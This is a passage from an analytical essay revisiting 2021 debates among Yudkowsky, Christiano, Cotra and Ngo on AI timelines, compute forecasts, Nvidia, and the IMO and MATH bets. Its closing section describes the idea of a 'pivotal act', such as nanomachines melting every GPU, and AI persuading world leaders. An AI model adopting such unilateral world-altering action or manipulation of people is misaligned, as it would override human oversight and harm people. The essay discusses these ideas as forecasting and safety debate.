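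These sites also serve paying customers, so not all of the money goes toward AGI, and no company has disclosed a training run that cost close to $100 billion. But Yudkowsky was talking about spending on a whole project, and by that measure the first sign he named in Christiano's favor has appeared.

The second threshold is still far off. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, up 77 percent from $410 billion the year before, according to a Financial Times count that Tom's Hardware reported after the first-quarter results. Amazon and Alphabet raised their plans in July. The two years of spending come to a little over $1.1 trillion, about a ninth of Christiano's $10 trillion total. If the four companies' spending kept growing by 77 percent a year, they would pass that total in 2030, but they would have to spend about $7 trillion in that year alone.

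Competition for researchers has also pushed up pay. Cotra asked whether good hardware and software researchers would earn $20 million a year before the end. In 2025 The New York Times reported that Meta had offered one young researcher about $250 million over four years, roughly three times Cotra's annual figure.

Most of the money has been invested in the hope of future profit, as Christiano expected. These four companies' planned investment for 2026 was more than five times the combined run rates the press reported for OpenAI and Anthropic. If that hope fades, investment could fall sharply, which would be a problem for a forecast that depends on investment continuing to rise.

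### The Nvidia forecast

Christiano's most specific financial prediction was that Nvidia would fall relative to other companies that gain from AI. He thought Google's own AI chips were nearly as good as Nvidia's, and that Nvidia could charge ten times what its chips cost to make only because of its lead. He didn't expect the lead to last. Few companies had found it worth competing with Nvidia while it sold few chips outside gaming, but he thought more would as the market grew. He also predicted that computing would get cheaper as Nvidia's markup shrank, though more expensive silicon would offset part of this.

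He had already lost one version of the bet by moving most of his Nvidia money into other semiconductor companies over the previous year. Those companies rose 50 percent, while Nvidia rose 70 percent. He said this only made him like the bet more, and proposed comparing Nvidia with TSMC. Yudkowsky warned that comparing two stocks is noisy, and that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan might hurt TSMC.

Over the next year both stocks fell, Nvidia's somewhat further than TSMC's. Then ChatGPT appeared, and by the end of 2025 Nvidia's shares were worth about eight times their price on the day of the conversation, while TSMC's were worth about two and a half times theirs.

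Nvidia's reported data center revenue grew just as fast, from $2.9 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2021 to $107.6 billion in the same quarter of 2026. That is a little over five doublings in five years, the rate Christiano had forecast for Codex.

Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making what it sells, also rose, from about 65 percent in the autumn of 2021 to 74.8 percent in the autumn of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). On average, it now sells its products for about four times what they cost to make, up from a little under three. These figures cover the whole company, including gaming cards, so they don't directly test his tenfold markup on AI chips. But data centers now provide 93 percent of revenue, so a collapse of that markup would have lowered the overall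 margin.

Christiano identified the right competitors but greatly overestimated how fast they would take business from Nvidia. Anthropic agreed in October 2025 to use up to a million of Google's chips. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia's sales to the largest cloud companies, several of which design their own chips, rose 71 percent in the year to October 2026, while sales to its other data center customers rose 195 percent. Nvidia also expected its margin to fall to between 71 and 72 percent in the following quarter, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026). That would be a small decline from a very high level, five years after his prediction.

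### What has reached world output

Shulman predicted that the use of AI chips would keep growing enormously. Yudkowsky found this plausible, and said it was easy to imagine a world that "stays economically sad while engaging in massive AI chip usage." Growth figures so far fit this description fairly well. World output has grown 3 to 4 percent a year since 2022, by the International Monetary Fund's estimates, and American output grew 2 to 3 percent a year from 2023 to 2025.

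AI's clearest effect on those figures has come from building data centers rather than from using them. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in computing equipment and software made up about 4 percent of the American economy in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92 percent of its growth. The 92 percent figure overstates the effect because the United States imports much of the equipment, and imports are subtracted when calculating output.

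Companies are adopting AI, but few can point to large profits from it. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that the share of American firms using AI, as measured by a Census Bureau question, had risen from 18 to 22 percent in eight months. McKinsey found the same month that 40 percent of firms with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 percent.

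This is some evidence for Yudkowsky, because Christiano's other sign was AI that looks smart but adds little value. However, customers are paying tens of billions of dollars for AI, and they may gain more than they pay. Yudkowsky himself pointed out that when several companies compete, their earnings can be much smaller than the value they create.

At the end of their first debate, Christiano proposed world growth of 10 percent in a single year as a test that would come before his four-year doubling. Yudkowsky wanted to exclude a rebound from a pandemic, which was reasonable because output was growing by about 6 percent that year after the slump of 2020. He agreed that growth of 10 percent clearly caused by AI would sound much more like Christiano's prophecy coming true. That rate is still far below what economists call explosive growth. In *The Great Inflection?*, a debate in Asterisk, one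 participant calculates that a decade of 20 percent annual growth would equal about 90 years of ordinary progress.

World output is now around $117 trillion, so growth of 10 percent would add nearly $12 trillion in a year, compared with less than $4 trillion in an ordinary year. AI would have to supply the other $8 trillion. The reported annual revenue run rates of OpenAI and Anthropic add up to about $135 billion. If that revenue tripled every year, it would reach about $11 trillion in four years. That is roughly the pace Christiano's view requires, but it is a lot to expect from a trend only a few years old.

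A year of 10 percent growth would settle the matter in Christiano's favor, but he complained that Yudkowsky could not win such a bet until doom. Another of Christiano's estimates can be tested earlier. He thought that by the time AI took over the work of improving AI, making and researching hardware and software would probably make up 10 to 20 percent of the economy. The four largest investors' spending in 2026 is about 0.6 percent of world output. If AI takes over the work of improving AI while the industry is still anywhere near its present size, Christiano will have been wrong about the order of events, whatever happens to growth afterwards.

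## Whether computing power can date the arrival of AGI

Christiano's economic tests give an order of events but no dates. Ajeya Cotra had tried to estimate a date in a long 2020 draft report for Open Philanthropy, known in the field as "biological anchors." She estimated how much computing power it would take to train an AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and when somebody could afford that much. Yudkowsky thought that nobody could know how much computing power it would take, and that estimating it from biology was worse than admitting ignorance.

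### Six estimates from biology

Cotra measured computing power in FLOP, or arithmetic operations such as one multiplication. She asked how many FLOP it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 methods. The human brain was her only proof that general intelligence is possible, so she asked how much computation had gone into producing it. That question has several reasonable answers, and she used six, which Epoch AI set out in a 2022 summary of her report.

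| Anchor | What it counts | Middle estimate in FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Training a brain-sized network on examples lasting up to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | Training a network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same as the short horizon, with examples of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
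| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with examples of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All the computation in animals' nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

She kept the remaining 10 percent for the possibility that all six estimates are far too low.

For the evolution anchor, she assumed that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time and that the average one computed as much as a nematode, a tiny worm. Her first figure for the lifetime anchor was 10²⁷. She raised it because engineers' designs are usually less efficient than nature's, and because 10²⁷ implied a good chance that a project the size of AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing StarCraft, would already have been transformative.

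Cotra gives most of the weight to the three neural network anchors. For these, she multiplied the brain's computation per second of experience by the length of one training example in seconds, and then by the number of examples a network of that size needs, which she estimated partly from scaling laws. The length of an example, or horizon, is roughly how long a system must act before its trainers can tell whether a change made it better. That takes a moment for a program that guesses the next word, but perhaps years for one that runs a company. Cotra called the horizon her largest uncertainty, and her range for it runs from one second to a billion seconds.

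### When somebody could afford it

Cotra extended three trends for the second half of the calculation. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years, and that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years until it had fallen a millionfold. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025 until it reached 1 percent of the GDP of the world's largest economy.

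Together, these gave a probability of about 8 percent that transformative AI would be affordable before 2030, 47 percent before 2050 and 78 percent before 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid sounding too precise. She thought the model overstated the chances for the next few years, when a lack of data or testing could still hold up a project with enough chips, and understated them for later decades, by which time researchers would probably have found another way to build transformative AI.

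### Yudkowsky's reply

*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) is a fictional dialogue in which Yudkowsky argues with a series of forecasters, including the roboticist Hans Moravec in 1988, an anonymous person who has counted 10⁴³ operations in the evolution of the brain, and finally Open Philanthropy. He tells the anonymous person and Open Philanthropy that they have corrected the previous forecaster's mistake but kept the more basic error.

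He argues that the date of AGI depends on three things. The first is how much computing power is available, which anyone can graph. The second is how much people know about building minds, which nobody has a good way to measure. The third is how much computing power AGI requires at each level of knowledge, and he thinks almost nothing is known about that. This requirement falls as knowledge grows, and AGI arrives when the rising supply of computing power meets it, so the hardware trend alone cannot show when that will happen.

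Yudkowsky compared predicting AGI's arrival from the brain's computing power to predicting it from the brain's energy use. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because everyone knows that chips and brains use energy very differently. He expected AGI and brains to use computation just as differently, and thought the comparison of computing power looked reasonable only because people know so little about how either would use it. The analogy is a weaker objection to Cotra's neural network and genome anchors, which also rely on measurements of real networks, than to the lifetime and evolution anchors, which count biological computation directly.

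Cotra had allowed for better algorithms, but Yudkowsky thought the rate of improvement she assumed was absurdly slow. If the computing power required halves every two to three years, he said, then 2006 methods should have been able to play Go at a professional level with only 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's computing power. In 2006 researchers could not usefully train networks more than a few layers deep, so more hardware would not have helped much. Scott Alexander replied in *Biological Anchors* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) that a program with enough computing power could always play Go by searching every possible game. Finding a better method therefore just means doing a possible thing with less computation, which Cotra's model already includes. This is right in principle, but it only helps a forecaster if the computation required falls at a steady rate.

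Christiano gave some evidence on this from chess in the comments on the dialogue. Modern algorithms need about 50 times less computing power to match the program that won the 1995 world computer championship, while modern hardware cuts the cost by far more than 1,000 times, so hardware looks much more important. But software looks more important if the target is the playing strength of 2015, because faster machines alone can't bring the old programs up to that level. Nobody knows which comparison is closer to AGI.

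Yudkowsky also doubted that Cotra's method would work at any scale. He guessed that the exact GPT design, enlarged to the size of a brain, would stop improving at about the level he expected of GPT-4. Laboratories have since built models much more capable than GPT-4, but they also changed the training, so nobody has run the experiment he described.

He also charged that forecasters settle on whatever date sounds reasonable. He cited Charles Platt's joke that strong AI is always thirty years away, and noted that Cotra's median forecast in 2020 was 2050.

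Near the end of the dialogue, the character who speaks for Open Philanthropy points out that Yudkowsky has contradicted himself by saying both that Cotra's estimate carries no information and that it is predictably too late. Yudkowsky concedes that there is "some justice to that." He settles on saying that biology provides very little information about the date and, separately, that he thinks Cotra's dates are too late. He declines to name a median but admits that he behaves like someone whose median is well before 2050.

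### The dispute over Moravec

Moravec's forecast was the test case for whether this kind of reasoning had failed before. He compared the retina, the best-understood circuit in the nervous system, with computer vision programs that do similar work, and concluded that matching the retina takes a billion operations a second. In *The Universal Robot*, he explained that scaling this up to the whole brain gives ten trillion operations a second, or 10 teraops. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he wrote that if the trend in computing costs continued, a $10 million supercomputer would reach 10 teraops before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer would do so by 2030.

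The hardware arrived early. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec noted that Virginia Tech had connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured their combined speed at more than 10 teraops. Sony's PlayStation 5, which cost $500 in 2020, is rated at about the same speed.

In the dialogue, the imaginary Moravec predicts strong AI for about 2010, when he expects supercomputers to match the brain's computing power. Supercomputers reached that level, but nobody knew how to make one think. Yudkowsky concluded that a forecaster who can predict hardware progress still cannot predict when strong AI will arrive.

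Christiano called this reading uncharitable. He took Moravec to mean that AI would transform the world sometime between 2010 and 2030, with wide error bars, and in 2021 that period had nine years left. Another reader cited a passage in the book that puts human equivalence forty years away, in 2028. Branwen pointed to a later paper, in which Moravec (1998) expected hardware to be cheap enough in the 2020s, and said that Moravec treated hardware as something researchers need before they can start. Yudkowsky replied that Moravec had ten years before the 1998 paper to watch his earlier prediction become less likely.

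Moravec's history of his forecasts supports Christiano's reading. By the mid-1980s, he recalled, it seemed unlikely that AI researchers would get a supercomputer to themselves, so he cared about when a cheap machine would be fast enough. But the same history also supports a better argument for Yudkowsky than the one in his dialogue, because Moravec's estimates kept rising. In 1974 he thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo program could assemble enough computing power in about ten years. By the end of the 1970s he was saying twenty, and by the time he wrote the book, thirty or forty. His estimate of what the brain requires also rose, from one trillion operations a second to ten trillion and then to a hundred trillion.

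Karnofsky, in his reply to Yudkowsky, instead judged Moravec against the conventional view in 1988, when nearly everyone thought human-level AI was too remote to discuss. Given his own median of about 2060, Karnofsky thought Moravec's forecast of 2010 to 2020 looked impressive by comparison, and better still if Yudkowsky was right that AGI would come sooner.

They were judging different things. Moravec was closer than his contemporaries, but his reasoning left out the computation needed for training. Yudkowsky said this was a fair omission in 1988, when AI programs did not have a long training phase. Training one of the largest models of 2025 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would take a 10-teraop machine 1.6 million years.

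Ray Kurzweil's forecast shows how much such dates depend on the estimate of the brain's computing power. In 2001 he put it at 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, two thousand times Moravec's figure, and expected a $1,000 computer to match it in 2023. A graphics card at about that price in 2023 was a few hundred times too slow, at the usual numerical precision.

### An upper bound on the date

Karnofsky's main answer was that Yudkowsky had misread what the report was for. Cotra estimated when somebody could afford to build AGI by training a giant network with the methods of 2020, but she did not assume that developers would do it that way. She chose that route because it is expensive and unimaginative. By the time somebody can afford it, somebody will probably have built AGI that way or found a cheaper way. Her estimate is a "soft upper bound" on the date, and a new method would only bring the date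 forward. Karnofsky had made the same case in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, where he said he agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard.

This answers the 20-watt analogy, because someone can put an upper bound on the computing power a task needs without knowing how people will eventually do it. But the answer works only if the compute-heavy method leads to AGI at all, and Yudkowsky thought it probably didn't. Karnofsky thought something not far from the GPT design probably would, given decades of further improvement, and remarked that most of Yudkowsky's dialogue was about other things.

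The report is also hard to treat purely as a bound, because Cotra moved her estimate later to allow for unforeseen obstacles and presented the result as a rough central guess. This removes some of the safety margin that a bound needs.

In response to Platt's joke, Karnofsky pointed out that his own median was forty years away, not thirty, and that several people who had drawn on the same report had medians of fifteen years or less. The report therefore doesn't push everyone toward thirty years, but it also does little to settle the date. Karnofsky acknowledged that it gave people who expected AGI soon for other reasons no argument for changing their minds.

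### What six years of data changed

In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander looked for the source of the forecast's error, since few people still expected AGI to take until the 2050s. He relied on John Crox's comparison of the forecast with Epoch AI's measurements. Cotra had been fairly close on spending and chip prices, but she had expected better algorithms to increase effective computing power by about 30 percent a year, and Epoch AI's figure was 200 percent. Hardware and algorithms together had increased effective computing power 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold she forecast, a difference that multiplies to almost 700-fold over six years.

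Cotra had based her rate mainly on a study of image recognition, which measured how much less computation later networks needed to match AlexNet. The computation required had halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower halving time of two or three years, reasoning that researchers make faster progress on a narrow test than on general ability. Later work found that progress is slowest on easy tasks, where researchers have already made most of the possible reductions in computation, and matching AlexNet had become an easy task. She had warned that she had spent the least time on this part of the model.

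Yudkowsky had mocked this number, and the error was in the direction he expected, but he had also said that such a model was beyond repair. When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Tom Davidson's version of the model, which also allows for AI speeding up research, the median moved from Davidson's original 2043 to 2030. Alexander took this as evidence that the method was sound. The evidence is weak, since many forecasters already believe in a date around 2030 and nobody can check it yet.

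The largest training runs are still below most of the anchors. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI estimated about 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4 and 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4, one of the largest runs of 2025. Cotra's anchors assume the algorithms of 2020, so a fair comparison must adjust for five years of algorithmic improvement. At a factor of three a year, Grok 4's training was equivalent to about 10²⁹ FLOP in 2020 terms. That exceeds the lifetime anchor, but Grok 4 did not transform the world, so the anchor was too low, as Cotra suspected. Leading laboratories rarely publish figures for their newest models, but another year of the same growth would put the largest runs of 2026 at about 10³⁰ FLOP in 2020 terms, still almost a hundred times below the short-horizon anchor.

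If effective computing power kept growing 10.7-fold a year, it would reach the short-horizon anchor in 2028, the medium one around the end of 2030, the long one in 2033 and the evolution anchor in 2037. A factor of 100,000 between the short and long horizons therefore shifts the date by only five years. Similarly, when Alexander removed every anchor except a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, the model's estimates barely changed. At this pace, the choice of anchor matters much less than the growth rate, which depends on companies continuing to multiply their spending.

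Alexander also thought METR's measurements had ruled out the shortest horizons, since AI could already do tasks lasting hours and was still not AGI. But METR measures how long a task a finished model can complete, while Cotra's horizon is the length of the examples a model learns from. Models trained mostly to predict the next word can now complete tasks lasting hours, which suggests that models can learn more from short examples than she had feared.

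### Cotra's later dates

Cotra moved her median forecast to 2040 in August 2022. One reason was that she had lowered her threshold to AI that could automate enough research to speed up its own development. She also thought it more likely that training on short examples would be enough, and deep learning had improved with scale for two more years without meeting a serious obstacle.

Since then Cotra, who now works at METR, has paid more attention to what models can do than to how much computation went into them. On January 14, 2026, she expected the best model's time horizon on software tasks to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year (*I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Planned Obsolescence, 2026). Within weeks METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, and the model had solved 14 of the 19 longest tasks at least some of the time. She raised her guess for the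 end of 2026 to more than 100 hours. She also suspected that most projects of several months are bundles of shorter tasks, so an AI that reliably did two weeks' work might be able to keep much longer projects going.

She put the chance that AI would take over all AI research by the end of 2026 at 10 percent, and thought it much more likely within three to five years. She did not give a new median. Agents still seemed worse than people at judging which research to do. But for the first time, she wrote, "I don't see any solid trend we can extrapolate" to rule out this happening soon.

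## The forecasts and bets, and how they came out

Cotra could tell how far off her forecasts had been because she had published numbers. Christiano wanted Yudkowsky to publish numbers too, and the two men spent much of the autumn of 2021 looking for something to bet on. They found one clear disagreement, over whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

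### Why most of the bets fell through

Yudkowsky expected some trends in AI to break upward but did not claim to know which, so he wanted to bet on a portfolio of them. When he, Christiano and Cotra returned to the subject on September 22, Cotra proposed choosing a set of benchmarks and betting on how many would rise above the trend for models of their size within two or three years. Yudkowsky agreed in principle, but he foresaw arguments about what counts as a break. He also expected benchmarks that already had a trend to stay on it for the next few years, partly because researchers work to raise the score itself. He was more confident about breaks in how intelligent a system seems to people, which is much harder to measure.

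Each man also thought his own view was the ordinary one, so each would begin by looking at the data. Yudkowsky imagined pointing to a trend that favored him and Christiano promising to extend it. Yudkowsky would then have to reply, "No that is MY trend." He thought they might do better if they saw only a quantity's values for 2010 and 2011 and guessed the rest. That would have tested their theories rather than their skill at reading graphs, but they never tried it.

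On September 21, Christiano and colleagues had discussed a comparison with stock options, which can pay out when a price moves sharply. Yudkowsky thought someone who expects a smooth world should sell cheap insurance against jumps. Christiano would sell only at around the market price, or a little below it for sharp rises. Cotra pointed out that Christiano trusted markets more than Yudkowsky did and had no reason to undercut them. She was right, because Christiano didn't deny that jumps happen.

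The biggest obstacle to betting was that Yudkowsky's firmest predictions were about the last phase before disaster, when "bets can no longer settle." Christiano later suggested paying him slightly earlier, once it was clear that four years of rapid growth could no longer happen first. For example, Yudkowsky would win if the economy grew 50 percent in a year after growing less than 10 percent the year before. Christiano admitted that even on these terms, it would be hard for Yudkowsky to win before 2045 unless the world was ending.

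Other ideas for bets failed when the two compared their probabilities. Yudkowsky suggested that a machine proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers, would fit his view better if it came before AI had sped up economic growth. Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that it would come before sustained growth of 7 percent a year, and guessed that Yudkowsky would say over 90 percent. But Yudkowsky was not sure that the chance of a proof before the end of the world was even 50 percent, and Christiano then said that an early proof would not surprise him much.

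Christiano preferred to look for a single clever idea that helped more than a fourfold increase in computing power would. He said finding one within a few years would be very surprising. Yudkowsky doubted that companies would publish the figures needed to check this for expensive models. OpenAI proved him right in 2023 when it released GPT-4 without disclosing the model's size or how much computation went into training it.

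### The Olympiad bet

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for secondary-school students. Contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours, each with three problems worth seven points apiece. About one contestant in twelve wins a gold medal. In 2019 a group of researchers set the IMO Grand Challenge, to build an AI that could win a gold medal.

The disagreement came up in the comments on one of the published logs. Yudkowsky said he would not be surprised if AI made sudden progress in proving theorems in 2023 and met the challenge in 2024. Christiano initially gave AI a 1 percent chance of meeting the challenge by 2024 and a 4 percent chance by the end of 2025. A reader noted that forecasters on Metaculus put the chance at about 8 percent by 2025, and Yudkowsky answered that his own figure was at least 16 percent.

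Christiano, who had competed in 2008, then went through the contests from 2011 to 2020. He thought a very impressive theorem prover could plausibly have won gold in two of those years and might have in another four. He had underestimated how often solving four of the six problems is enough for gold. He raised his probability to 8 percent and added a harder test.

Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* set out the terms early in 2022, with credibility rather than money at stake. Yudkowsky put the chance of an AI winning gold above 16 percent, and Christiano put it below 8. The AI had to be built before one of the contests of 2022 to 2025 and work under that contest's time limits. Christiano also gave less than a 4 percent chance to an AI solving the hardest problem in any of those years. The hardest problem was normally problem 6, but it was problem 3 if problem 6 was geometry, or if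 problem 3 was combinatorics (problems about counting and arrangement) and problem 6 was algebra. Yudkowsky gave no figure for the hardest problem.

The Grand Challenge required the AI's makers to release it as open source, but both men waived this requirement. According to a trader on Manifold's play-money prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano also said he would concede regardless of whether the proofs were in ordinary language or in code that a computer could check.

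### The contests of 2024 and 2025

In July 2024 two DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of that year's six IMO problems and scored 28 points, one short of gold. AlphaProof solved problem 6, which only five contestants solved. But problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra, so under Christiano's rule the hardest was problem 3, which neither system solved. Even if they had solved it, the result would probably not have counted, because people had translated the problems into formal code for them and some solutions took up to three days.

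A year later, models from two laboratories reached gold-medal scores. OpenAI announced on July 19, 2025, that an experimental reasoning model had solved five of the six problems under contest conditions, scoring 35 points, the threshold for gold. OpenAI had recruited three former medalists to grade the proofs. On July 21, Google DeepMind reported the same score for a version of its Gemini model. The Olympiad's coordinators had graded Gemini's answers, and the contest's president confirmed the result. Both models worked in ordinary language within the contest's time limit of four and a half hours.

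Neither solved problem 6, which asked for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can cover a 2,025-by-2,025 grid while leaving exactly one square uncovered in every row and column. It counted as the hardest problem because it was in combinatorics. Christiano lost on the gold medal, but no AI solved the hardest problem, an event to which he had given less than 4 percent. He confirmed the result, and the Manifold market resolved to yes.

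Both men had thought a gold unlikely, and several commenters made closer forecasts. One gave it 30 percent. Another, who had won a silver medal and helped choose problems for a similar contest, argued that AI could probably already solve most of the geometry problems and would soon solve the easier combinatorics ones, so it could win gold without solving the hardest problem. The market had traded at 40 percent or more soon after it opened.

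### How far the result should move a reader

Yudkowsky had given an AI gold a probability of 16 percent and Christiano 8 percent, so the result doubles the odds in Yudkowsky's favor. Someone who had thought them equally credible should now favor Yudkowsky by two to one, and someone who had favored Christiano by four to one should still favor him by two to one. Christiano called this one bit of credit. If no AI had won gold, the odds would have shifted toward Christiano by a factor of 92/84, or about 1.1. Before the outcome was known, Christiano had invited Yudkowsky to raise his probability so that Yudkowsky could win more credit. If Yudkowsky had said 50 percent, the gold would have multiplied the odds in his favor by more than six.

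A reader objected that even doubling was far too much, since neither man had studied the question for long. Another commenter added that the bet compared two people thinking for a few hours, which is a poor measure of their theories of AI. Christiano largely agreed, writing that neither had particularly careful views. So the bet justifies a factor of two at most.

The margin also favored Christiano a little. He had said that if an AI won gold, there was only about a 20 percent chance it would solve all six problems, and he suspected that Yudkowsky would put the chance at 50 percent or more. The models solved five. Yudkowsky never confirmed the 50 percent estimate, but if it was right, Christiano would regain a factor of 1.6 after losing a factor of two.

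Christiano had also said in advance that a gold might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to 40 percent and of a sudden takeoff from 30 to 50 percent, though the increases would be somewhat smaller if the AI could not solve the hardest problems. He did not think the bet tested his main argument, because few people were working on theorem proving and there was no trend to extrapolate. But the systems that won gold in 2025 came from one of the most crowded parts of AI. Although the gold came earlier than he expected, the public had seen a slightly weaker system the year before, as his view would predict.

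### The MATH benchmark

Cotra had suggested a bet, which could have been settled much sooner, on MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published it in March 2021. Their best model solved about 7 percent of the problems. A computer science doctoral student who did not especially like mathematics solved 40 percent of a sample, and a three-time Olympiad gold medalist solved 90 percent. Larger models did hardly any better than small ones. Hendrycks and colleagues calculated that, if that trend continued, a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40 percent.

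Cotra expected Christiano to forecast scores on the MATH benchmark from how they rose with model size, and asked why Yudkowsky wouldn't bet that progress would be faster. Yudkowsky first wanted to know that Christiano wasn't using the same default forecast he would use, so they made no bet.

That summer Jacob Steinhardt, who had helped create MATH, paid professional forecasters to predict how well models would score on it. They expected about 13 percent by June 2022, 21 percent by June 2023, 31 percent by June 2024 and 52 percent by June 2025. On June 30, 2022, Google announced that its model Minerva had reached 50 percent, close to what the forecasters had expected for June 2025. In September 2024 OpenAI's o1 solved about 95 percent of a 500-problem subset, and MATH was no longer much use for comparing the best models.

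Yudkowsky would probably have won a bet against the professional forecasts. He might not have won one against Christiano, who had warned that scores on hard problems stay flat for a while and then rise, and wanted to look at problems of varying difficulty. Scores did follow that pattern, but Christiano gave no number, so we can't tell how close he would have come. Minerva was also an existing kind of system. Google had taken a very large language model, trained it further on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics, had it write out its steps, and used the most common of many answers. With a single attempt, the model scored about 34 percent, still well above the forecast.

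### How long AI stays near the human level

Yudkowsky offered one prediction about the years before the end, which was that the time between an AI first managing some narrow task and passing the best humans at it would keep getting shorter, as he thought it had from chess to Go. Christiano was keen to bet on this and offered to estimate how long AI would take to go from the level of a median high-school student to that of an Olympiad medalist.

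The table gives rough dates for four kinds of contest. The starting date for Go is counted back fourteen stones, from a strong amateur to a middling one, assuming that programs gained one stone a year before 2012, as Grace found.

| Contest | Level of an ordinary competitor | Level of the best, or near it | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1967, MacHack plays in tournaments | 1997, Deep Blue beats Kasparov | 30 years |
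| Go | About 1998 | 2016, AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol | 18 years |
| Competition mathematics | 2022, Minerva | 2025, gold at the Olympiad | 3 years |
| Competitive programming | 2022, DeepMind's AlphaCode ranks around the middle | 2025, OpenAI's models outscore every team at the university world finals | Under 4 years |

The times shrank, as Yudkowsky predicted. The mathematics figure is a little too short, because some students still scored higher than the AIs in 2025. The last two rows are not independent, because the same kind of reasoning model produced both results.

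Christiano had also said that such steps would take years rather than decades, so these figures do little to show whose view was right. Yudkowsky had worried that somebody would collect the data and both men would claim to have predicted it. But Christiano had also said that computers took decades to go from strong amateur level to that of the best human in both chess and Go. That was wrong for Go, where it took about four years, from 2012 to 2016. In chess it took fourteen years, from 1983, when a program first earned the title of master in the United States, to 1997.

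The more important version of Yudkowsky's forecast was that once AI could replace most programmers paid $50,000 a year, it would soon replace most of those paid as much as a top Go player. A contest gives the programmer a short, complete problem, whereas Codex, he said, was only "playing part of the game." Nobody can measure the time between the two stages of replacement yet, because AI has not replaced most programmers even at the lower salary.

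### How many bets it would take

Christiano made other forecasts on November 4, 2021, when he and Yudkowsky asked each other about 2024. He expected machine translation to be as good as that of an above-average bilingual person typing as fast as possible. He gave Tesla a one-in-three chance of having fully self-driving cars. If Tesla failed, he gave its rival Waymo a 10 percent chance of operating in about half of the big American cities.

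These forecasts did fairly well. By 2024, chatbots could translate a typed conversation about that well, Tesla's cars still needed an attentive driver, and Waymo sold rides in only a few cities. Christiano was wrong to expect Google to have a large lead in translation. Anthropic's general chatbot Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first in most of the language pairs at the field's main annual contest in 2024. Yudkowsky gave no probabilities of his own, so even the successful forecasts don't measurably favor Christiano over him.

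Christiano argued that he should gain credit every time something boring happens. At the probabilities in the Olympiad bet, 8 percent for Christiano and 16 percent for Yudkowsky, it would take about eight boring outcomes to cancel one surprise. If surprises really happened 16 percent of the time, a reader would need nearly ninety independent questions like this one to expect odds of twenty to one in Yudkowsky's favor. If they happened 8 percent of the time, it would take somewhat more than a hundred to favor Christiano as strongly.

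Ninety benchmarks would not be enough, because their scores rise together. Reasoning models raised scores in mathematics and programming within the same few months, so a portfolio of both would largely count one event twice. A better portfolio would include questions that a single advance in AI cannot settle, such as how much companies spend or how soon they can sell a new ability. Christiano also offered bets on such quantities, but Yudkowsky replied, "I don't think I know numbers."

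## Ngo and Yudkowsky on whether capable planners are dangerous by default

In their first conversation, in September 2021, Ngo asked Yudkowsky whether an AI could become far better than people at mathematics without wanting anything in the outside world. Yudkowsky thought this might be possible but didn't think it would help, because he knew of no theorem whose proof would stop somebody else from building an AI that destroys the world.

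### From pivotal acts to search

Yudkowsky's argument starts from the view that the first builders of AGI must use it to stop anyone else from building a deadly one. He calls an action that does this lastingly a pivotal act. He assumes that people cannot do it unaided, since otherwise they could do it now. His usual example is building microscopic machines that copy themselves, spread through the open air and melt every GPU, the type of chip that trains most neural networks. He said he did not plan to do this and had an easier act in mind, but that act was just as politically unacceptable, so he used the GPU example to show how much power is necessary.

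Yudkowsky thought that leaving alignment research to AIs, as Ngo suggested, would be more dangerous than having them design tiny machines, because they would have to write AI code and understand human psychology in great detail. On September 8 Ngo mentioned two political acts. AI could help monitor every AGI project, so that the United States and China could work together without suspecting each other of racing in secret, or it could produce evidence of danger alarming enough to make leaders slow AI development. Yudkowsky said that countries do not behave like that, and that the AI would contribute little to the monitoring plan anyway. He objected to using AI to persuade leaders because he thought superhuman manipulation was about the worst domain in which to try to align an AI.

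Yudkowsky next argues that every act he thinks would work needs a long series of actions that leads to one narrow result in a complicated world. To find such a series, a system has to search over paths through time and pick the ones that score highest. He calls this consequentialism, which here is unrelated to the ethical theory. A cat does a little of it when it catches mice from many different starting positions.

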